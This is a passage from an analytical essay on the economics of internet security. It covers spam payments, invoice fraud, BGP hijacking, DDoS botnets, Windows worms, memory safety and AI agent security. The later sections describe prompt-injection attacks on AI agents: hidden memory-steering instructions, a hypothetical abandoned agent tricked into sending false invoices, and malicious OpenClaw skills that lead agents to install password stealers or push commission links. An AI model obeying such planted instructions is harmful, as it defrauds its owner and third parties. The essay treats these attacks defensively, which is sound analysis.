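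Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One registrar had sold almost 40% of the domains, but spammers could easily switch registrars and buy new domains for under a dollar each. They could also rent a thousand hijacked computers for between $5 and $200. But getting a new merchant account usually took days or weeks of checks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Only two card networks, Visa and Mastercard, reached most Western buyers.

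Trademark owners acted on this. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that several software and drug companies made test purchases and used them to complain to Visa, whose contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. Visa then warned the merchant's bank that it could be fined. The banks were liable by contract, and they could hardly ignore this because they needed the card networks.

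In *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. They did adapt. In a 2016 talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected investigators so that they could refuse test purchases while serving real customers. The processors probably would not have done this if the complaints had not hurt them.

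### Fraud that passes every check

In business e-mail compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier, lawyer or manager and persuades someone to send money to the wrong account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these figures from victims' complaints:

| Year | Business e-mail compromise: complaints | Business e-mail compromise: losses | Phishing and spoofing: complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
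| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | 298,878 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | 193,407 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 191,561 |

Business e-mail compromise cost victims an average of about $123,000 per complaint in 2025, and only investment fraud cost more in total. Phishing complaints fell by about a third in 2024, the year of the new rules for bulk senders. The rules may have helped, but the category also includes text messages and phone calls, and many victims never complain. Phishing was still the most frequently reported crime in 2025.

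Authentication hasn't stopped frauds like the false invoice because criminals can send messages that pass all three checks. They can use a lookalike domain such as example-billing.com and set up the checks correctly, just as a lookalike website can get a valid certificate. They can also steal the password to the supplier's own mailbox. The message then leaves from an approved server with a genuine signature, perhaps as a reply in a conversation about a real invoice. Sender authentication confirms only which domain sent a message, so customers can't rely on it to judge whether an invoice is genuine.

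Central filtering is weaker here too. A criminal who stands to gain $123,000 can write a message for just one victim, so no earlier recipient could have reported it to the operator.

Banks can still interrupt the payment. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri followed instructions in a message that seemed to come from a title company, and sent more than $1.3 million to a criminal's account. The FBI had the account frozen. The next month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The earlier freeze had alerted the receiving bank, so the city's bank recalled the money. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 fraud cases, not all of them by e-mail. As in *Click Trajectories*, criminals can replace a message more easily than a working bank account.

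### Central filtering for AI agents

A company whose agent serves millions of customers could learn from attacks as a mailbox operator does. Google appears to have built much of what this requires. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google records each newly discovered attack in a central catalogue, generates variants of it, and uses them to retrain its detectors and its Gemini models. Because retraining takes time, Google can also change a central set of rules, for example to block a pattern of text or require the user's confirmation. A single change can protect Google's customers without them having to do anything.

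The catalogue's four listed sources are Google's human testers, its automated attack software, researchers who claim bug bounties, and public reports. User reports are not among them. This difference from spam may last. People can report spam because they read it, but someone whose agent reads hidden instructions on a web page may never see them.

Mail operators can look for such instructions. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 attempts by 31 companies to influence the memory of AI assistants. Some companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Most of these attempts were pushy marketing rather than theft, but they show that operators, who see many people's mail, can detect attacks on agents as well as on people.

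Google's researchers searched a public archive of billions of web pages for prompt injections. Many of those they found were harmless examples in research papers and security articles, which a simple filter would block along with the real attacks. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, though most looked like experiments or pranks.

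There is less evidence of sharing between companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Meserole (2026) listed six members in testimony that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It gives no figures and does not mention prompt injection by name. The forum's main concern is large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, so a trick that makes shopping agents overpay might not be a priority. The forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies.

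If agents follow the pattern of e-mail, central filtering should work best against attacks that criminals repeat thousands of times. An instruction written for one company's agent and placed in a document that only that agent reads would be as hard to catch as a well-written false invoice.

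## Routing and traffic floods: protection that depends on other networks

Google can protect Gmail's users by filtering the mail that reaches its own servers. That approach fails when another network announces routes that send your traffic elsewhere, or when a million hijacked cameras send you more data than your connection can carry. Both attacks are best stopped on equipment that belongs to someone else, who gains little by stopping them.

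### How Pakistan Telecom took YouTube offline

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours. Each neighbour adds its own number to the route and passes it on, until most networks have a path to the block. If two announcements cover the same address, routers use the one for the smaller block. BGP has no way to check that a network holds the addresses it announces.

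In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom created a route that led YouTube's addresses nowhere. The route should have stayed inside Pakistan, but the company also announced it to PCCW Global, the carrier that connected it to other countries. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a study by Europe's address registry, reconstructed what followed:

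1. YouTube was announcing 208.65.152.0/22, a block of 1,024 addresses.
2. Pakistan Telecom announced 208.65.153.0/24, which covers 256 of them, and PCCW forwarded the announcement.
3. Routers around the world preferred the smaller block and sent YouTube's visitors to Pakistan.
4. More than an hour later, YouTube announced the same 256 addresses itself, then split them into two blocks of 128. These were smaller still, so they began to draw traffic back.
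5. PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's routes.

Users could not reach YouTube from 18:47 to 21:03 UTC, according to Refice's *YouTube (Prefix) Hijacking*. YouTube had made no mistake and could do little to prevent the diversion. PCCW could have prevented it by accepting only routes to addresses that Pakistan Telecom or its customers held. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* called the underlying problem "transitive trust", because each network relied on the one before it to have checked the route.

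### What route checks verify and miss

Engineers' main defense is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), whose core standard dates from 2012. The regional registries that hand out addresses also certify who holds them. The holder of a block of addresses can then sign a record naming the network allowed to announce it and the smallest piece that network may announce separately. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) explains that other networks run software that downloads and verifies these records, and their routers compare each announcement with the results. An announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if it contradicts one, and "not found" if no record covers it.

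A record for YouTube's block would have contradicted Pakistan Telecom's announcement, so PCCW could have rejected the announcement automatically. But if YouTube had written the record to allow only the full block of 1,024 addresses, its own emergency announcements would have been invalid too.

RPKI's origin check covers only the last network on the route, the one that supposedly holds the addresses. If Pakistan Telecom had announced YouTube's full block and falsely claimed to be YouTube's direct neighbour, the route would have passed the check because it ended at YouTube's network. The check also misses leaks, in which a network announces a genuine route to a neighbour that should not receive it, diverting traffic.

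BGPsec, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2017, was meant to protect the whole path, but hardly anyone has deployed it. Each network signs the route and names the next network, so nobody can invent a step. But the chain of signatures breaks at the first network that doesn't take part, so early adopters would gain almost nothing, as with DNSSEC. Routers would also have to verify a signature for every step of every route, and CircleID warned in 2008 that cryptographic versions of BGP might be too much for routers' processors.

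A newer method, ASPA, asks less of routers. Each network publishes a list of the carriers it buys connections from, and others can reject routes that contradict the lists. The three checks catch different problems:

| False route | Origin check | BGPsec | ASPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network announces someone else's addresses as its own | Catches it | Misses it without the origin check | Misses it |
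| A network pretends to be the real holder's neighbour | Misses it | Catches it | Often catches it |
| A network leaks a genuine route | Misses it | Misses it | Often catches it |

The number of networks with an ASPA record rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. By July 2026, the share of networks with a record was 2.54%, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026).

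APNIC's *Beyond origin validation* (2026) predicts, based on ordinary economics rather than observation, that attackers will move to networks that don't check. In one of its examples, an attacker who legitimately holds a large block of IPv6 addresses (the newer, longer kind) could split it into 524,288 pieces and announce each one. Every announcement would pass the origin check, and the global IPv6 routing table would more than triple from its current size of about 219,000 entries.

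### Why filtering lags behind records

*Routing security in APAC* (Hermoso, 2026) reported that by February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 37.7% had no record and 2.0% were invalid. Only 26.6% of the vantage points in APNIC's measurements were behind networks that rejected invalid routes. The share was 61.3% in the North American registry's region and 13.2% in the Asia-Pacific.

The incentives for the two steps differ because a network that publishes a record protects itself, while a company that filters routes bears the cost and the risk of mistakes to protect that network. Li found in *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* that thousands of routes remain invalid, and that leased addresses are a major cause. A carrier that drops such a route may cut off an honest business. A mistake in a record can also cut off a network, as when North Korea misconfigured a record for its own addresses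 and lost its internet connection, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Clark, Testart and colleagues (2023) add in *A path forward* that routing security is complex and expensive, and gives an internet provider little advantage over its competitors.

Even so, false routes spread less far than one might expect from the 26.6%. Kentik, which analyses network traffic, found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. Internet Society's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* attributes this mostly to the largest carriers. When a large carrier rejects a route, the route often has no other way to reach the networks behind that carrier. Sparkle, another of these carriers, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026 (IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* (2026)).

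A few organisations can also make a large difference to the records. Kentik found that coverage of China's routes rose from 4% in April 2026 to 81% by about July, after the national registry began publishing records for the country's main providers. A single record for China Mobile grew from 69 entries to 19,975. The technology had existed for years, so the obvious explanation is a decision by the registry and a few very large companies. (The records help other networks reject false routes to China. They don't show that Chinese networks filter.)

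MANRS, a voluntary programme that began in 2014, tries to spread such habits. Its members promise to filter false announcements from their customers. China Telecom, which was involved in several major leaks between 2010 and 2019, joined in late 2020, and Kentik knows of no major leak by a Chinese telecom company since. That is encouraging, but the timing doesn't show how much MANRS contributed. Large carriers elsewhere began to reject invalid routes at around the same time, so some later mistakes may not have spread.

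### Forged source addresses

A traffic flood, or distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, sends a website so much traffic from so many machines that real visitors can't get through. Attackers can multiply their traffic by forging the source address on each packet. They send short requests to public servers with the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their longer replies to the victim. Replies from one directory-lookup protocol, CLDAP, are tens to hundreds of times larger than the requests (Cloudflare, 2026). If the replies are 100 times larger, an attacker who sends 1 gigabit per second directs 100 gigabits per second at the victim. Cloudflare estimates that this can knock most unprotected data centres offline.

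In May 2000, a few months after the floods against Amazon and other large sites, the Internet Engineering Task Force recommended, in a document known as BCP 38, that internet providers drop any packet whose source address doesn't belong to the customer sending it. A provider can do this easily because it knows which addresses it gave each customer. A few networks further along, traffic from many customers has mixed together, and a forged address looks like any other.

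The provider pays for the filter and handles complaints when it blocks a legitimate customer, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. This externality has slowed adoption. In the Spoofer project, volunteers try to send forged packets from their own connections. In 2019, about a quarter of the networks they tested let the packets out. The volunteers are not a random sample, but recent attacks also show that gaps remain. Cloudflare (2026) reported that floods using forged queries to DNS servers rose by 215% in the third quarter, although they made up only 3.43% of network-level attacks. CLDAP floods had surged in the second quarter and then almost disappeared.

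Large carriers have partly solved the problem of false routes, but they can't solve the problem of forged addresses in the same way. A false route has to spread widely to do much damage, so a few big networks can contain it. An attacker can forge addresses from any one network that doesn't filter them.

### Mirai and its successors

Some floods don't need forged addresses. In 2016 a program called Mirai searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and home routers, and tried about 60 factory-set combinations of user name and password. At its peak it controlled around 600,000 devices. An infected camera still worked, so its owner had no reason to notice. Many owners did not know that their camera had a password, and on some models they couldn't change it. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but another copy often reinfected it within minutes. Product rules for connected devices came later.

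That September Mirai flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with about 620 gigabits of traffic per second. Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, stopped because of the cost, and Google took over the protection. In October a flood hit Dyn, which ran DNS for many well-known sites, and people across the United States and Europe had trouble reaching Twitter and Netflix.

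Ten years later the same kind of attack is much larger. Cloudflare estimates that the Aisuru botnet, a network of hijacked devices, has 1 to 4 million machines. Criminals could rent parts of it for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars (Cloudflare, 2025). In November 2025 the related Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets produced a record flood of 31.4 terabits per second, about fifty times the one against Krebs. It lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare stopped it automatically (The Hacker News, *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record*, 2026).

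In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which had together infected more than three million devices. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the seizure of domains and servers that controlled the devices. Such seizures can stop criminals from sending commands to the infected cameras and routers, but they don't repair them.

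Cloudflare counted 130 floods above 1 terabit per second from January to March, 805 from April to June and 251 from July to September. It suggests that the takedown may explain the third-quarter drop, but this is doubtful because the number rose sixfold immediately after the takedown. New botnets had also appeared by then. Mirai-type traffic in August alone made up about a fifth of all the network-level flood traffic that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter.

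### Protection from a few large firms

Since victims can't make strangers filter their traffic or repair their cameras, most have turned to companies that can absorb a flood. A website's owner directs visitors to the company's network, which spreads the incoming traffic over many data centres, discards the flood and forwards the rest. Cloudflare says it has 500 terabits per second of capacity in more than 330 cities. The record flood would use about 6% of that, but it is over 3,000 times what a site with a 10-gigabit connection could receive. The defence also has to be fast, because 96% of the attacks in the third quarter ended within ten minutes, often before a person could have responded.

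Cloudflare includes basic protection against floods in its free service, and few people doubt that a firm of its size can stop attacks that would overwhelm an ordinary company. It blocked 18.2 million network-level attacks in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier. These figures cover only Cloudflare's own network, and the company has a commercial interest in making floods look frightening. Almost all the attacks were below 1 gigabit per second, but 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm many unprotected websites.

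Under this arrangement, one firm's mistake can affect a large part of the web. IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure* reported that an error in the configuration of an internal database disrupted Cloudflare's network for about three hours on 18 November 2025. ChatGPT and X were among the affected services. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an Aisuru flood. On 5 December, a change intended to protect customers from a newly discovered software flaw caused another outage of about 25 minutes. For most small sites the arrangement is probably still worthwhile, since a few hours offline does less harm than being exposed to attack by anyone with a few hundred dollars. It is harder to accept for society as a whole, because thousands of sites that would once have failed at different times now go offline at once.

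### AI agents that no vendor can update

A company that hosts its own AI model can replace it for every user at once. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file of numbers that determines how the model behaves, and anyone can download and run it. The developer can release a safer version later, but can't change or recall the copies people already have.

Some of those copies will keep running after their owners lose interest in them. Suppose an employee sets up an agent with an open-weight model to answer a company's e-mail, then leaves, and nobody switches it off. Two years later an attacker finds a prompt injection that newer models resist but this one follows, and uses it to make the agent send false invoices to the company's customers. The invoices come from the company's real mailbox, so they pass every sender check. The customers lose the money, and the company may have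 forgotten that the agent exists.

As with Mirai, a known weakness stays open on a machine nobody looks after, and strangers are harmed. Abandoned agents may be less common than abandoned cameras, because running a capable model takes expensive hardware or rented computing, and somebody may notice the bill. Agents that rely on a hosted model also stop working when the vendor retires it, unless someone connects them to another. But each abandoned agent could do more damage than a camera, since it may be able to read private mail or spend money. Police would also find it harder to cut off the attacker, because botnet devices usually get their instructions from servers that police can seize, while an attacker can send instructions to an agent in an ordinary e-mail.

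*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safeguard borrowed from network security, a checkpoint between each agent and everything it contacts. The checkpoint would allow, edit or block each action, or ask the user, under rules that the agent can't change. A company has a better reason to pay for this than a provider has to follow BCP 38, because the checkpoint protects the company's own data. But somebody has to install the checkpoint and keep its rules current, and an abandoned agent has nobody to do that. A simple list of permitted recipients also wouldn't stop the false invoices, because writing to customers is the agent's job.

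Outsiders would then depend on hosting companies and mail operators to notice the abuse and shut the agent down. Cloudflare's free feed of addresses that send traffic floods is a precedent. More than 800 networks use it to find hijacked machines among their own customers. However, a single false invoice from a genuine mailbox is harder to recognise from outside than a flood.

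## Personal computers and browsers: safer defaults after the worms

A series of worms between 2001 and 2003 pushed Microsoft to change Windows on hundreds of millions of computers. Microsoft could make these changes remotely, which no company could do for the cameras that Mirai infected.

### Slammer and its contemporaries

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, fit in a single small packet of data and spread without anyone opening a file or clicking on anything. An infected computer sent copies to random internet addresses. If a machine at one of those addresses ran an unpatched version of Microsoft's SQL Server database, or of its smaller relative MSDE, it became infected and started sending copies too.

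The Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that infections at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. SDSC, the supercomputing centre in San Diego, observed more than 75,000 infections. At the initial pace, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Code Red, which infected 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubled every 37 minutes and would have taken about ten hours to reach that number. Slammer slowed only because its own traffic filled the networks it used. It had no instructions to steal or delete anything, but the congestion cut off many sites and stopped thousands of Bank of America's cash machines.

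Microsoft had published a fix before each of the main outbreaks:

| Worm | Date | What it attacked | Age of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 2001 | Microsoft's web server | One month |
| Slammer | January 2003 | SQL Server and MSDE | Six months |
| Blaster | August 2003 | Windows 2000 and XP | 26 days |

Owners had to find and install these fixes themselves. Many people with MSDE didn't know they had it, because it came inside other programs.

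### The monoculture argument

Several things about Windows made such outbreaks easy. It ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, so one flaw gave an attacker a huge number of targets. Copies of the same version arranged their memory identically, so an attack that worked on the attacker's own machine usually worked on everyone else's. Windows also accepted network connections for services that most owners never used.

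In September 2003, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's "near-monopoly status itself magnifies security risk", because a single attack could disrupt everything that depended on Windows (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). They also warned that Microsoft could use security as a reason to tie customers more closely to its products. They wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy, and they wanted Microsoft to publish some of its technical specifications. Geer's employer, the security consultancy @stake, fired him, saying that he had not obtained its approval for the report (EDRi).

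The analyst Michael Gartenberg disagreed, saying in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that any popular system attracts attackers, and that Macintosh users regularly had viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was larger. Slammer partly supports him. SQL Server was far from a monopoly, yet the 75,000 machines Slammer infected were enough to congest the internet. In 2004 the Witty worm spread through only about 12,000 computers, all running one company's security software. Splitting the market evenly among three operating systems would still have left attackers plenty of targets, but it would have limited how much a single attack could bring down, which was the main concern of Geer and colleagues.

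Their argument leaves out an advantage of monopoly: Microsoft could also repair most of the world's PCs by changing one product.

### Microsoft's changes after January 2002

In December 2001 Michael Howard, a Microsoft engineer, spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*. Howard recalled in a retrospective by Microsoft (2022) that Gates had read it by the following Monday. On 15 January 2002 Gates told all employees that "trustworthy computing" was the company's highest priority. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites the New York Times, 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training.

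The training grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, which Microsoft made compulsory for most products in 2004. Developers had to list likely attacks while designing a product, avoid functions known to cause flaws, test the product with malformed data and pass a security review before release. Microsoft wanted to catch flaws early instead of adding security at the end (Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10*).

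In August 2004, Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update that turned on the system's firewall. XP had included a firewall since 2001, but it stayed off unless the owner found the setting and turned it on. The firewall blocks connections that the computer did not request, so a home PC with an unpatched flaw no longer caught a worm like Blaster just by going online. The update also urged owners to let Windows install future fixes automatically. Some programs stopped working until their users opened the firewall for them, which was trouble that Microsoft had avoided causing developers in the Windows 95 years.

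The new defaults didn't end worms. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, using a flaw that Microsoft had repaired a few weeks earlier. It got around the firewall through file sharing, which many offices had allowed, and through USB sticks. The firewall also did little about malicious e-mail attachments and web pages, because the user's own computer requests that data, and criminals relied on such attachments and pages more and more. Service Pack 2 closed the route that Blaster had used, but this shift, together with Bellovin's point that thieves need a working network, makes it hard to say how much the update reduced crime overall.

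### Why Microsoft acted without liability

Microsoft's licences disclaimed nearly all responsibility for damage, so the threat of lawsuits explains little of why the company improved its security. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributes the Trustworthy Computing memo to Code Red, Nimda and the "I Love You" e-mail virus. But these mostly harmed other people, so they don't by themselves explain why Microsoft acted.

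The most likely reasons were Microsoft's reputation and sales. Fisher (2002), in *Gates*, described the memo as an effort to repair the company's poor reputation just before it launched .NET, its new software for online services. Business customers could also leave. After Nimda, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both Nimda and Code Red to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server, and Apache, a free competitor, was already more popular. When The Register printed the memo, it complained that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation to stop Outlook from automatically launching malicious attachments.

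Microsoft's near-monopoly may also have helped. People knew that the worms had exploited Microsoft's software, but few could name the maker of a camera in the Mirai botnet. And because developers had little choice but to write for Windows, Microsoft could inconvenience them with little risk of losing them.

### Memory protection

Slammer and Blaster both used a buffer overflow. Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a name, and an attacker sends 200. If the program doesn't check the length, the extra bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the name. This can include the return address, which is where the processor continues after it finishes the current task. The attacker replaces it with the location of instructions in the long name, and the processor runs them.

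Engineers added three obstacles without rewriting the programs. The first is a random value placed in front of the return address. An overflow that reaches the address normally changes this value too, and the program shuts down if it detects the change. The second marks memory that holds data as non-executable, so the processor won't run instructions hidden in a name. Service Pack 2 added this protection to PCs whose processors supported it.

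The third obstacle, address randomisation, moves parts of a program to different places in memory. It gives identical copies of Windows some of the diversity that Geer and colleagues found lacking. In Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, each system library could load at one of 256 positions. A worm that guessed blindly would be right about once in 256 attempts, and most wrong guesses would crash the program and end the attack.

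All three protections made attacks harder, but attackers found ways around each of them, for example by stringing together pieces of the program's own code or by using a second flaw to learn where things were in memory.

### Browser sandboxes

A browser constantly reads complicated files from strangers, so some of its flaws will let an attacker take control of it. In early browsers, the attacker could then do anything the user could. Chrome, which Google released in 2008, split the browser into two parts. One part draws the page inside a sandbox, where it cannot open the user's files or start other programs. To do anything the sandbox blocks, it must send a request to the other, more trusted part, which accepts only a limited set of requests.

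An attacker now needs one flaw to take over the part of the browser that draws pages and another to escape the sandbox. In 2018 Chrome for desktop computers also began putting different websites in separate processes, so a hijacked page would have more trouble reading data from the user's bank. Both protections were much easier to introduce than DNSSEC because website owners did not have to change anything.

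### Memory-safe languages

Sandboxes and randomisation limit what an attacker can do with a memory error. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, rejects code that might use memory after the program has released it. The finished program also checks that each access stays within bounds. In C and C++, the older languages behind most operating systems and browsers, programmers have to prevent both kinds of error themselves.

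Google started using Rust for new parts of Android and left most of the old code alone. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The count had also fallen steeply, so the lower share doesn't just reflect an increase in other kinds of flaw. Google also found about 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line in its Rust code than in its C and C++ code.

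Google withdrew Rust changes a quarter as often as C++ changes, and they spent 25% less time in review. This gives other companies a selfish reason to switch to Rust, which internet providers never had for adopting route filtering or BCP 38. But Rust does not prevent the 80% of vulnerabilities that aren't memory errors, such as missing permission checks, and billions of lines of C and C++ remain in use.

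### App stores and code signing

A program can be free of memory errors and still be malicious. Code signing helps users find out where a program came from and whether anyone has altered it since it was signed. The developer signs the program with a private key, and the operating system checks the signature. Windows and macOS warn about programs from unknown developers but usually let the computer's owner run them anyway.

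Apple went further with the iPhone, where since 2008 ordinary users have been able to install only apps that Apple has reviewed and signed. Apple can also withdraw an app or cut off its developer. iPhones have had few mass outbreaks of malware, but it is hard to tell how much the review contributes, because each app also runs in a sandbox.

The control that lets a company block malware for everyone also lets it block competitors and political speech. In 2019 Apple removed an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police, and its Chinese store has excluded many tools for getting around censorship. Apple has also charged developers up to 30% of their sales. European law has required Apple to permit other app stores since 2024, but Apple still checks and signs the apps they offer.

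### CrowdStrike and the risk of automatic updates

Automatic updates give a supplier standing permission to change other people's computers. The security company CrowdStrike had this permission at many airlines, banks and hospitals. Part of its software runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the system, so that it can watch other programs and resist malware that tries to switch it off.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its customers' Windows computers. The rules made its software read a 21st value from a list of 20. The software ran in the kernel, where such an error stops the whole computer, so the machines crashed. Many crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that they had already disabled 8.5 million computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

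CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed about 8.5 million computers. These were under 1% of Windows machines, so market share understates how much depends on a supplier. Customers could postpone new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but not updates to its detection rules, such as this file. If the company had tried the file on 1% of the machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since started releasing updates in stages.

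Waiting to install a fix is also dangerous, and has become more so. Blaster appeared 26 days after the fix for the flaw it exploited. In a recent campaign against Gitea, a program for storing source code, a working attack was public the day after the fix (Pogorelec, 2026, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*). A staged release that takes hours still makes sense, but a company that tests each fix for a month is taking a considerable risk.

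### OpenClaw and its add-on store

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that first appeared in November 2025 and was briefly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. It runs on the owner's computer, where it can read files, execute commands and use the owner's accounts. People extend it with skills, which are small packages built around a text file of instructions for the agent to follow. Most users get skills from ClawHub, a public store. Snyk, a security company, found that skill submissions rose from under 50 a day in mid-January 2026 to over 500 a day by early February.

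Criminals began publishing malicious skills for OpenClaw almost at once. Koi, another security company, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. The malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and software updaters. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) traced 314 malicious skills to one account. Newman had written in *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* that viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years after personal computers went on sale, whereas OpenClaw's users faced malicious skills about three months after its release.

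The typical attack needed no flaw in OpenClaw:

1. The user installs a skill that claims, for example, to fetch stock prices.
2. Its instructions list a "prerequisite" that has to be installed first.
3. On Windows this is a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. On a Mac it is a command to paste into the terminal.
4. The download steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

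VirusTotal's usual antivirus engines found nothing wrong with the stock-price skill, because the package contained almost no code. The Mac program in Koi's investigation had no certificate from Apple, and the script that downloaded it removed the labels macOS uses to recognise files from the internet. An iPhone would have refused to run the program.

### Screening on ClawHub

*OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported that ClawHub was sending each new skill to VirusTotal by 9 February. An AI model reads the whole package, including the instructions. ClawHub approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans all skills daily. OpenClaw said this was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can use ordinary language to misdirect an agent. ClawHub later added its own review, ClawScan, and a tool from the chip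 company NVIDIA.

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published the results for nearly every skill in the store on 31 May. Next to Koi's counts they look encouraging:

| Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Rated malicious | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 2,857 | 341 (12%) | Koi |
| 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 (under 8%) | Koi |
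| 31 May | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | ClawHub's automated review |

Screening and removals probably drove out much of the crude malware, but the May figure leaves out anything the automated review wrongly passed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One for stock traders used the same fake prerequisite as the February campaign and was marked "Pass". Another hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a small number for such a large store, but nobody knows how many others got through.

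The warnings may be a bigger problem. ClawHub rated 25,504 skills, or 38%, as suspicious, and many of these were legitimate tools with broad or poorly explained powers. Google delayed Chrome's warning until it would be rare enough for people to heed, but ClawHub's users would see a warning on more than a third of skills. The scanners' results don't offer an easy way to shorten the list, since 82% of the skills they flagged were flagged by only one scanner.

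Attackers can also put the instructions where scanners don't check. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested this by hiding malicious instructions in the pictures of 36 skills. The best of five public scanners flagged 11.1% of the skills, and most of its alerts were about content that was there before the instructions were added.

Attackers also used skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. They copied existing skills, waited for people to install the copies, and then added code that stole passwords and keys. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* found that one family of these skills displayed over 1.7 million installs and was still trending on 1 August, three weeks after it first trended. One user can account for several installs, so the number of victims is unknown. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but people who had already installed them must delete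 them by hand (TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*).

ClawHub acted within days of the first reports, while Microsoft took three years to get from Code Red to Service Pack 2. But ClawHub's screening is more like the antivirus software of the 1990s than Service Pack 2, because a skill that gets through can still use everything the agent can reach. VirusTotal pointed out that this is the owner's whole system unless the owner sets up a sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compared four agents, and only NVIDIA's NemoClaw ran the entire agent in a sandbox.

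A sandbox turned on by default would have stopped much of the password theft, at least where the agent itself ran the download. It would have done less against another of Unit 42's five finds, a skill that gave financial advice. The skill fetched a list of about 60 products from its author's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that paid the author a commission. An agent that gives financial advice has to be allowed to fetch web pages and recommend products.

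## Payment cards: what happened when the cost of fraud moved

Microsoft improved Windows without having to pay for the damage that worms did. But when a payment card is used for a fraudulent purchase, the customer, the customer's bank or the shop always has to pay. Courts, regulators and card companies have moved that cost several times, and the results show how much liability can achieve.

### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

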